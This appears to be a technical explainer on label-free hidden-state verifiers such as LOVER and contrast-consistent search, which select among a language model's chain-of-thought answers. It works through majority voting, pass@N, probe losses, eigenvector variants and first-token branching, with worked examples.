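# Unsupervised hidden-state verifiers for choosing among chain-of-thought solutions

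## Choosing one answer from several attempts

An unsupervised hidden-state verifier is a small classifier that helps choose among several answers a language model has given to the same question. Its input is the numbers the model computes internally while processing each answer, and it learns to separate good answers from bad ones without any examples marked correct or incorrect. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, LOVER. It extends contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free technique from 2022 that worked only for yes/no questions.

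Such a classifier is needed because language models are inconsistent. On a moderately difficult question, a model often answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and whoever runs it has to choose one answer.

### Chains of thought and why they differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes in ordinary language before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write such steps by putting eight worked problems in the prompt. When they had the model instead write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so the content of the steps mattered. Chain-of-thought prompting has since become standard, according to *Agentic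 Large Language Models* (2026).

Two attempts at one question differ because of how the model picks each token. It gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, and, in the form that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) set out in *Generative Verifiers*, converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\gamma$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

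At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token ("greedy" decoding), so it writes the same text every time. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different word can lead two attempts to different answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that a solution soon becomes unrecoverable once it goes off course. Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K collection of grade-school word problems. Newer models can backtrack, but their attempts still vary. In *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), the share of questions that at least one of 32 attempts gets right is on average 14.4 percentage points higher than the accuracy of one attempt, across six models and four benchmarks.

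Suppose a model answers this invented problem six times. A beekeeper brings 12 jars of honey to a market. Two jars break, and the beekeeper gives another to a friend and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How many dollars does the beekeeper earn?

| Candidate | Chain of thought | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 jars; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| 2 | All 12 jars would bring 24; three unsold jars cost 6; 24 − 6 = 18 | 18 |
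| 3 | 12 − 2 = 10 jars; 10 × 2 = 20 | 20 |
| 4 | Two jars break, so 10 are left, at 2 dollars each | 20 |
| 5 | 12 × 2 = 24; the broken jars lose 4; 24 − 4 = 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 | 9 |

Each row is a candidate solution, meaning one complete chain of thought with its final answer. The correct answer is 18. Candidates 3 to 5 leave out the gift, and candidate 6 has the right number of jars but stops before the price. Candidates with the same final answer form an answer group, so the N = 6 candidates fall into M = 3 groups.

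Best-of-N selection means drawing N candidates and returning the one, or the answer, that some rule prefers. The simplest rule is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. If $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate $i$, the vote returns

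$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The idea behind voting is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The beekeeper's problem breaks that assumption because forgetting the gift is an easy mistake, and three candidates make it, so the vote returns 20. How much this matters depends on the proportion of candidates that are correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) gives figures for questions whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When most of the samples were right, voting succeeded 99.1% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 99.7% on GSM8K. For the remaining questions, the paper's counts imply success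 rates of only about 39% and 18%, respectively. Voting can even make results worse on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it did so for small models from two families on most of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

### Having a right answer and picking it

Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct. For $n$ questions, with $y_{ij} = 1$ when candidate $j$ for question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise,

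$$\text{Pass@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\exists\, j \le N : y_{ij} = 1).$$

Pass@N is the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that can only choose among the candidates. The beekeeper's problem counts as a success under pass@6 and as a failure under majority voting. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the accuracy of such a method as pass@N times how often the method picks a correct candidate when there is one. Drawing more candidates raises the first factor, while the second depends on the selector.

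Pass@k can be much higher than majority-vote accuracy. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 answers per question from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, pass@200 was 99.0% and majority voting scored 92.0%. The scores were 97.8% and 50.0% on 46 zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, and 73.3% and 26.7% on 15 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. For one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. More sampling does not help in such a case, because the majority vote converges on the model's most probable answer. On AIME, voting over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than voting over 50.

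The Gemini 1.5 Pro result covers only fifteen problems and an old model. With newer models and fewer samples, the gap is smaller but still there. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems, with 16 responses each. Majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect selector could have corrected only that share of the errors.

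### Verifiers and their labels

A verifier is a function that scores how likely a candidate is to be correct. Best-of-N selection returns the candidate the verifier scores highest, so it solves the beekeeper's problem if that is candidate 1 or 2. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy to pass@N. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the amount by which a real verifier falls short of pass@N the "generation-verification gap".

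Most trained verifiers learn from candidate solutions labeled correct or incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues established this approach in 2021. They fine-tuned a language model on the GSM8K training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. They then trained a second language model to predict the label. Zhang and colleagues describe the version of this training that is now usual, in which the verifier gives each solution a score $r$ between 0 and 1. The loss is $-\log r$ if the solution is correct and $-\log(1-r)$ if it is not, so computing it requires a label for every solution.

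A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the growing risk of drawing a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Labels based on final answers also count a solution as correct when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. This may be uncommon. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that only two had got there by coincidence, though the sample was small and came from a single model. Step labels address the problem by marking each step separately. For candidate 6, they would mark the subtraction correct and only the ending wrong, whereas a final-answer label rejects the whole solution. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Lightman and colleagues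 scaled up this approach with human annotators in 2023 and released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels. Later methods are cheaper. One of them, Math-Shepherd, judges a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how many end correctly, which still requires the correct answer.

Much of the expense comes from obtaining the correct answers, since a program can compare two numbers for almost nothing. For GSM8K, paid contractors wrote the problems and other workers solved them again as a check. After repairs, a further round on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. Harder problems cost more to label, and in arguing for LOVER, Wang and colleagues point to the time it takes to annotate a single Olympiad-level problem. They also argue that expert annotators may favour familiar methods and mark down valid but unusual ones. That objection has some force against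 step labels but much less against final-answer labels, which leave little room for personal preference.

A small set of labels may not work as well as a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the scores of many existing verifiers and used labels to decide how much weight each should get. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average compared with full labels. Labels may also be unavailable for questions that nobody has answered yet. Formal proof checkers such as Lean give certain verdicts, but only on statements that someone can express in their formal language.

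### Hidden states and probes

Label-free verifiers such as LOVER use information from inside the language model instead of labels. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model turns a vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. Because each token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens, the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole question and chain of thought. By default, LOVER uses the last token's hidden state at a middle layer.

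A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The language model's weights stay frozen, so the model writes the same text with or without the probe. LOVER's probe is somewhat larger, a network with two hidden layers. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send the model questions and receive text cannot use this approach.

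Hidden states may hold information about correctness that neither the text nor the vote reveals, but access to them doesn't guarantee much improvement. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model scored 77.8% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when the candidate with the highest probe score was chosen from 32, compared with 77.1% for majority voting and a ceiling of 87.9%. The gap between the probe and the ceiling grew from 2.4 points with two candidates to 10.1 points with 32. Many probes also need correctness labels for training, so they don't avoid the expense of labeling.

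### What "without labels" leaves out

LOVER is unsupervised in the sense that its training uses no correctness labels for candidate solutions, no reference answers and no judgements of individual steps. Known answers are used only to measure the finished verifier's accuracy. This is stricter than some related work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also aim to avoid large labelled sets, but they assume labels for about 1% of the test questions in order to estimate how hard the task is.

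The method still needs questions, several sampled candidates for each, and a rule that extracts the final answer from each candidate's text. For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues trained LOVER on 7,000 questions. The answer groups depend on the extraction rule, and two of the three constraints that stand in for labels depend on those groups. Ma and colleagues give an example of extraction failing. Of eight candidates for one multiple-choice question, three yielded no readable answer, three gave A, one gave F, and one gave J, which was correct. The vote chose A, and the three candidates without a readable answer would have no proper group.

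LOVER's training also relies on at least one of the N candidates for each question being correct. In support of this assumption, Wang and colleagues report a pass@10 of 91.43% for a Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. The assumption would have failed for four in fifteen of the AIME problems that Zhao and colleagues used, even with 200 candidates for each.

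## A label-free probe for yes/no questions

Contrast-consistent search, the technique that LOVER extends, trains a probe without labels by using the fact that exactly one of the two answers to a yes/no question is right. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find out what a language model represents as true even when its output is false. A model may write something false, for instance, because it imitates human mistakes or because the people who rated its answers during training could not spot the errors.

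### From a question to a pair of numbers

CCS starts with a list of yes/no questions without answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. One of the beekeeper's candidates could become "Does the beekeeper earn 18 dollars? Yes" and "Does the beekeeper earn 18 dollars? No". The language model processes both texts, and CCS takes the hidden state of the last token in each, written $h^+$ for the "Yes" text and $h^-$ for the "No" text.

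CCS then subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own set, $\mu^+$ for all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ for all the "No" texts. A linear probe of the kind described earlier maps the results to two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$p^+ = \sigma(w^\top(h^+ - \mu^+) + b), \qquad p^- = \sigma(w^\top(h^- - \mu^-) + b)$$

Ideally, $p^+$ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

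$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability of zero. Some example values show why CCS needs both.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
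|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe trained on only one of the two losses could reach zero without distinguishing the texts, by giving every text 0.5 for the consistency loss or 0 for the confidence loss. When the losses are added, a probe that gives both texts the same number $c$ has a total of $(2c-1)^2 + c^2$, which is never below 0.2, so it can reach a lower total only by giving the two texts different numbers.

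Training starts from random weights and can end in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels. To answer a question, they averaged $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and compared the result with 0.5.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this comparison only tests whether $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. The constant $b$ then cancels, and the answer depends only on the sign of $w^\top(\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-)$, where the tilde marks a hidden state after mean subtraction. CCS can therefore answer correctly even if no single cutoff separates the true texts from the false ones. For the same reason, its outputs are poor guides to certainty. Fry and colleagues trained probes on two parts of the UnifiedQA model using BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading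 questions. The probe with the more confident outputs was right 52.3% of the time, and the less confident one was right 97.8% of the time.

### Why CCS subtracts the averages

The two texts in a pair differ both in whether they are true and in their last word, and the last word is much easier to detect. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. A probe that uses only the first number can give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its loss is almost zero on every question, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

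If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them sets the first number to zero in every text and leaves the second unchanged, so truth is the only difference left for the probe to use.

This works well only when "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often. After the subtraction, the truth difference within a pair is its original difference minus the average difference across the training set. Suppose four questions have differences of 4, 3, 1 and −2, where a positive number means that "Yes" is right. Their average is 1.5, so the differences become 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −3.5, and the third now has the wrong sign. If "Yes" were right every time and all the differences were equal, they would all become zero.

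Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that performance dropped considerably on two of those datasets when the answers were imbalanced. The drop appeared once the split reached 20/80 on IMDB film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

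The effect on worked solutions is less consistent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on GSM8K solutions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. CCS did significantly worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced. When every solution was incorrect, it did as well as with the balanced set or better. This surprised them, because mean subtraction should remove the truth signal in both cases. A verifier is more likely to face the harmful case, because a strong model gets most of its candidate solutions right.

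### Which end of the scale means "true"

The last two rows of the table of losses have the same low total, although one probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Training can therefore separate true texts from false ones without determining the label-free probe's polarity, meaning which end of its scale stands for "true".

Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring each test set under both labellings and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers, but only to choose between the two labellings. Under this rule, no probe can score below 50%, but the advantage from luck alone is small. On a test set of 400 questions, the usual size in their experiments, pure guessing would average about 52%.

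Fry and colleagues tested probes with random weights on five datasets and the hidden states of three models. The random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging what its training adds.

In principle, logic can settle polarity without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the combined statement "A and B" is also false, and the group the probe assigns it to is the false one. Burns and colleagues described this method but did not use it in their evaluation. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used it to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method depends on the model representing the truth of combined statements as well as simple ones. Evaluations still commonly choose whichever polarity scores better, as Canavan and colleagues also did.

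### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, trained on 60% and tested on the rest, and worded each task in about nine ways.

The main baseline was zero-shot answering, which picks the answer the model gives the higher probability. Many models favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues calibrated these predictions by moving the cutoff until half of them fell on each side. A probe trained with labels served as the supervised ceiling. The table also includes a simpler label-free method based on the top principal component, explained in the next part.

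| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

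The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point advantage over zero-shot answering comes largely from T5, without which the average gain would be just under two points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the task. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering. Its accuracy was still 12.5 points below that of the probe trained with labels.

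A probe would be of little use if it only recovered the model's own answers, so Burns and colleagues ran several tests of whether CCS does more than that. In the best-known test, they put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as a life expectancy of 10 years in the United States and an Olympic Games on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

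That result is narrow. The misleading text mostly had little effect on the other models, so CCS had little room to help, and on DeBERTa CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot prompting did, 3.1 points against 0.8. On UnifiedQA, CCS was robust when it used hidden states from the encoder, which processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used those from the decoder, which writes the output. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so zero-shot accuracy may have dropped because the text was strange rather than because it was false.

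Another test, which used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gives clearer support. The label was placed in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the last token should reveal little about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7%, and a method based on the outputs reached 71.6%. The hidden states evidently held information about the answer that the outputs did not reveal. However, this was sentiment classification, which is much easier than checking a chain of reasoning.

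### Does the loss matter, or the pairs?

The logical loss that CCS is named for may contribute little to its accuracy, since two methods without it did almost as well. The first uses the top principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues took the difference $\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-$ for each question, found the top principal component of these differences, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. With no consistency or confidence loss, this method averaged 70.1%, more than 98% of the accuracy of CCS. The second method, which searches for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, averaged 70.2%.

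Fry and colleagues compared several loss functions and also concluded that the exact loss is not essential and that CCS succeeds because of its contrast pairs. In their tests, the top principal component averaged 73.1%, two points above CCS. Their conclusion makes sense because the two texts in a pair share the question, topic and nearly all the wording. Taking the difference removes most of what they share, and truth may be one of the largest remaining differences. That would also explain why CCS sometimes worked when Burns and colleagues trained it on a single pair, although those results varied greatly between datasets.

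The simpler method is not completely different from CCS, though. If $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the two texts in a pair along some direction, the method looks for the direction that maximises

$$\sum (a-b)^2 = \sum a^2 + \sum b^2 - 2\sum ab.$$

The first two sums are large when texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last part is large when the two members of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Principal component analysis thus already includes rough versions of both terms. The wording of a verifier's pairs therefore deserves at least as much care as its loss.

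### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what each part of the loss contributes. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained each probe from 30 random starting points. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the consistency loss averaged between 60% and 70%. Probes trained with only the confidence loss averaged between 81% and 100%. (Their version of the confidence loss also rewards probabilities near 1.)

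The confidence loss was meant only to prevent the solution in which every text gets 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested this by blocking that solution in other ways, such as by fixing the length of $w$, but the consistency loss alone still did badly. Their explanation is that hidden states hardly vary along some directions. All the texts then lie close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and trivially add up to 1. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions by favouring those with high variation, whether or not they relate to truth.

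What the probe should look for, they argue, is consistency relative to the amount of variation. One of their two formulations finds the unit-length direction $w$ that minimises

$$w^\top\left(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\right)w = 2\sum_i (w^\top \tilde h_i^+)(w^\top \tilde h_i^-),$$

where the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the normalised hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" texts. Each question contributes the product of its two positions. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes −4 to the sum, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.01, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes +4. The best direction is therefore one along which the members of each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. In terms of the earlier equation, this keeps the $ab$ part and drops the two sums of squares.

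The solution is an eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, meaning a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Standard software can calculate all the eigenvectors directly, so the method needs no random starting points and doesn't risk stopping at a poor solution. The accuracy of ordinary CCS can vary widely with the starting point. On SNLI, another test of inference between sentences, it ranged from 49% to 90%. The eigenvector gave 82%, a little below the CCS median of 86%. Where CCS was already stable, the two methods matched almost exactly.

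The new form also avoids a weakness of the top principal component. When Schouten and Bloem took hidden states from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer, the top component scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while the eigenvector scored between 93% and 99%. The useful direction was still among the first few principal components but was no longer the first.

The eigenvalues also help diagnose bad data. If the pairs differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should stand out. On COPA, a dataset about likely causes and effects, two did. The direction with the largest eigenvalue was right just 53% of the time. In the examples, it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

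The eigenvalue form fixes the instability of CCS and signals when the data are ambiguous, but choosing the second direction on COPA still required human inspection or labels. It also does not determine polarity, since reversing an eigenvector gives an equally good solution. The difficulty that COPA illustrates is general. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that, for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe that tracks it has the lowest possible CCS loss.

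A different extension, polarity-aware CCS, checks whether a probe's verdicts hold up when someone negates the statement. "Polarity" here refers to whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, not to which end of the probe's scale means "true". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a statement with its opposite and add "Yes" and "No" to each, which makes four texts. From the four probabilities, they calculate a contradiction index. Suppose that the "Yes" and "No" probabilities for each statement add up to 1. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.85 for a statement and 0.88 for its opposite, the index is

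$$0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.12 \approx 0.77,$$

which signals a contradiction. With 0.92 and 0.14, it is about 0.20. Turning every probability $p$ into $1-p$ gives the same results, so the index can expose an incoherent probe but cannot reveal which end means "true".

### Where the yes/no form runs out

Wang and colleagues list LOVER as suitable for any reasoning problem with a correct answer. CCS needs two answers that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review, and its loss assumes that one of them is correct. A question like "How many dollars does the beekeeper earn?" doesn't provide such a pair, since two candidate answers such as 18 and 20 could both be wrong.

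One way around this is to ask a separate yes/no question about each candidate, as Canavan and colleagues did with GSM8K solutions. The results so far are modest. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67.0% accuracy for CCS on GSM8K, even with the best layer and the better of the two polarities. Another label-free method, which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, reached 77.0%.

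Asking about each candidate separately also wastes information, because CCS calculates its loss for one pair at a time. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for candidate 1, whose answer is 18, and the same for candidate 3, whose answer is 20. Each pair has a near-perfect loss of 0.01, although the two answers cannot both be right. Now suppose the probe accepts candidate 1 and rejects candidate 2 with the same confidence. Both end in 18, so their final answers must be right or wrong together, but each loss is again 0.01. The CCS loss does not connect one candidate with another, so a verifier for open-ended questions has to add that connection.

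## From sampled solutions to hidden-state features

LOVER's training losses link a question's candidate solutions to one another. To calculate these losses, LOVER first turns each question into a set of vectors. It generates N candidate solutions, makes two versions of each by adding a different sentence to each version, and takes one hidden state from each of the 2N texts. On GSM8K, how the candidates were generated affected accuracy more than the choice between LOVER and a majority vote.

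### Branching at the first token

LOVER generates candidates with a procedure that Wang and Zhou (2024) devised in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. The procedure takes the model's N most probable first tokens for the answer, starts one candidate with each, and decodes the rest greedily. Because no step is random, the same question always produces the same N candidates.

Wang and Zhou used ten candidates by default. They gave the model only the question, in a plain "Q: … A:" format, without worked examples or a request to show steps. In one example, they show five candidates from a pre-trained version of Google's PaLM 2. The question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs 5 dollars and every second one costs 60% of that. The correct answer is 64.

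| Rank of first token | What the model wrote | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amount alone | 60 |
| 2 | The amount alone | 60 |
| 3 | One sentence stating the amount | 60 |
| 8 | One sentence stating the amount | 60 |
| 10 | 16 × 5 = 80; the discount on 8 glasses is 16; 80 − 16 = 64 | 64 |

The candidates include both bare answers and worked solutions because the first token largely determines what kind of text follows. Once the model has written a dollar sign or a digit, it has to state a number. The tenth candidate starts with "We", which leads to a sentence about how to calculate the price. Openings that lead straight to an answer rank higher, which Wang and Zhou suggest may be because pre-training text contains mostly simpler questions.

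Ordinary sampling can also produce worked solutions, but it rarely does without a suitable prompt. If direct openings have 95% of the probability, ten samples will contain an average of 0.5 worked solutions. Branching uses each of the top ten openings exactly once, however improbable it is. Branching later in the text helps less with arithmetic, because a candidate that has already started with a wrong number rarely recovers. Later branching can work on other tasks, such as deciding whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

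Branching also changes what a majority vote measures. With ordinary sampling, an answer's share of the votes estimates the model's probability of giving that answer. With branching, an opening with a probability of 90% and one with 0.1% get one vote each. This gives worked solutions a better chance of winning, but in the table the wrong answer still leads by four votes to one.

The openings just below the top one may add little. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 GSM8K questions where the most probable opening led to a wrong answer. The second opening led to the right answer on 8 of them and the third on 2, compared with 23 for the fifth and 44 for the tenth. High-ranked openings often led to nearly the same mistake.

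Luo and colleagues therefore skipped some ranks and used the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th and so on. Within their method, this raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's Gemma-7B from 17.5% to 21.8%. But Wang and Zhou's original method scored 25.4% in the same tests, so the case for skipping ranks in arithmetic is weak. The figures are a better argument against using LOVER with only a few candidates, because its training assumes that at least one is correct.

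The first token still matters in newer models that reason at length without being prompted to. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in models trained on the outputs of stronger reasoning models, the structure, length and accuracy of a solution can depend on whether it begins with "Okay," or with "Let" or "To". According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), post-training concentrates probability on fewer first tokens, so ordinary sampling seldom tries the others. In these models, branching at the first token would mostly vary the style of reasoning rather than add reasoning that was missing.

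### How much the branching contributes

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of generating candidates for the GSM8K test set, using a version of Mistral-7B that was instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. Beam search keeps and extends several of the most probable partial texts at each step, so its candidates tend to be similar. The table also includes CoT-decoding, Wang and Zhou's full method, which selects an answer by the model's confidence in its answer tokens.

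| How the candidates were generated | Majority voting | CoT-decoding | LOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token branching | 43.82% | 47.76% | 53.14% |
| Temperature sampling (0.7) | 27.07% | 28.05% | 31.31% |
| Beam search | 24.79% | 24.94% | 28.20% |

LOVER is more accurate than the majority vote with all three kinds of candidates, by 9.3, 4.2 and 3.4 points. Switching from temperature sampling to branching raises accuracy more, by 16.8 points for the vote and 21.8 for LOVER. The majority vote over branched candidates is 12.5 points more accurate than LOVER with temperature sampling.

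Wang and colleagues conclude that the sampling method affects LOVER less than CoT-decoding, which is true of their leads over the majority vote. With temperature sampling, LOVER keeps a little under half of its lead, while CoT-decoding's lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.0. But LOVER's accuracy falls by more points than that of CoT-decoding or the majority vote.

Branching's advantage probably depends on the prompt not asking for steps. In the LOVER experiments, greedy decoding with this Mistral model scored only 16.15% on GSM8K, which suggests that its most probable opening often led to an answer without steps. Wang and Zhou tested a prompt that asks for steps on the pre-trained Mistral-7B. A vote over ten ordinary samples scored 12.9% without the prompt and 39.4% with it. CoT-decoding scored about 25% without the prompt and 48.4% with it. Asking for steps therefore raised accuracy more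 than branching did, though branching still helped when the prompt was used.

Instruction tuning has a similar effect to the prompt. It reduced the benefit of CoT-decoding over greedy decoding on GSM8K from 15.2 points to 7.0, and Wang and Zhou found that the number of openings mattered less after tuning. The LOVER paper's comparison does not include temperature sampling with a request for steps, which is how many people would generate candidates. LOVER's lead over voting in that setting could differ from all three leads in the table.

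### Two assertions for every candidate

LOVER next turns each candidate into a pair of contrastive assertions. If $q$ is the question, $s_i$ the $i$-th solution and $\oplus$ the joining of texts, the pair is

$$x_i^+ = q \oplus s_i \oplus T^+, \qquad x_i^- = q \oplus s_i \oplus T^-,$$

where $T^+$ is "This is a true answer." and $T^-$ is "This is a false answer." Candidate 3 for the beekeeper's problem, which forgets the gift and arrives at 20, becomes two texts that both contain the whole faulty calculation. The one that ends in $T^-$ is accurate. The six candidates for that problem give twelve texts in all.

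This removes the need for a yes/no question, because a proposed answer to any question can be called true or false. It also means the reasoning is in the model's context when it processes the assertion. A bare answer comes with no reasoning, so the hidden state can reflect only how the model interprets the number itself.

"A true answer" could refer to the final number or to the whole solution, and the number can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Wang and colleagues report results for only this pair of sentences. Since CCS seems to owe much of its success to its contrast pairs, it would be useful to test other wordings for LOVER, as Burns and colleagues did for CCS. The pseudocode in the LOVER paper's appendix also formats the sentences slightly differently, starting both with a lowercase letter and putting no space before them.

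Each member of a CCS pair ends with its answer, but both of LOVER's sentences end with a full stop, two tokens after the word that distinguishes them. The full stop's hidden state can still encode the difference, as it did in Schouten and Bloem's experiments.

### One vector per assertion

The language model processes each assertion, and LOVER keeps the hidden state of the last token at one middle layer. For Mistral-7B, the default results use layer 20 of 32. The probe receives this hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and returns the probability that the assertion is true. It does not receive the text, the final answer or the model's token probabilities.

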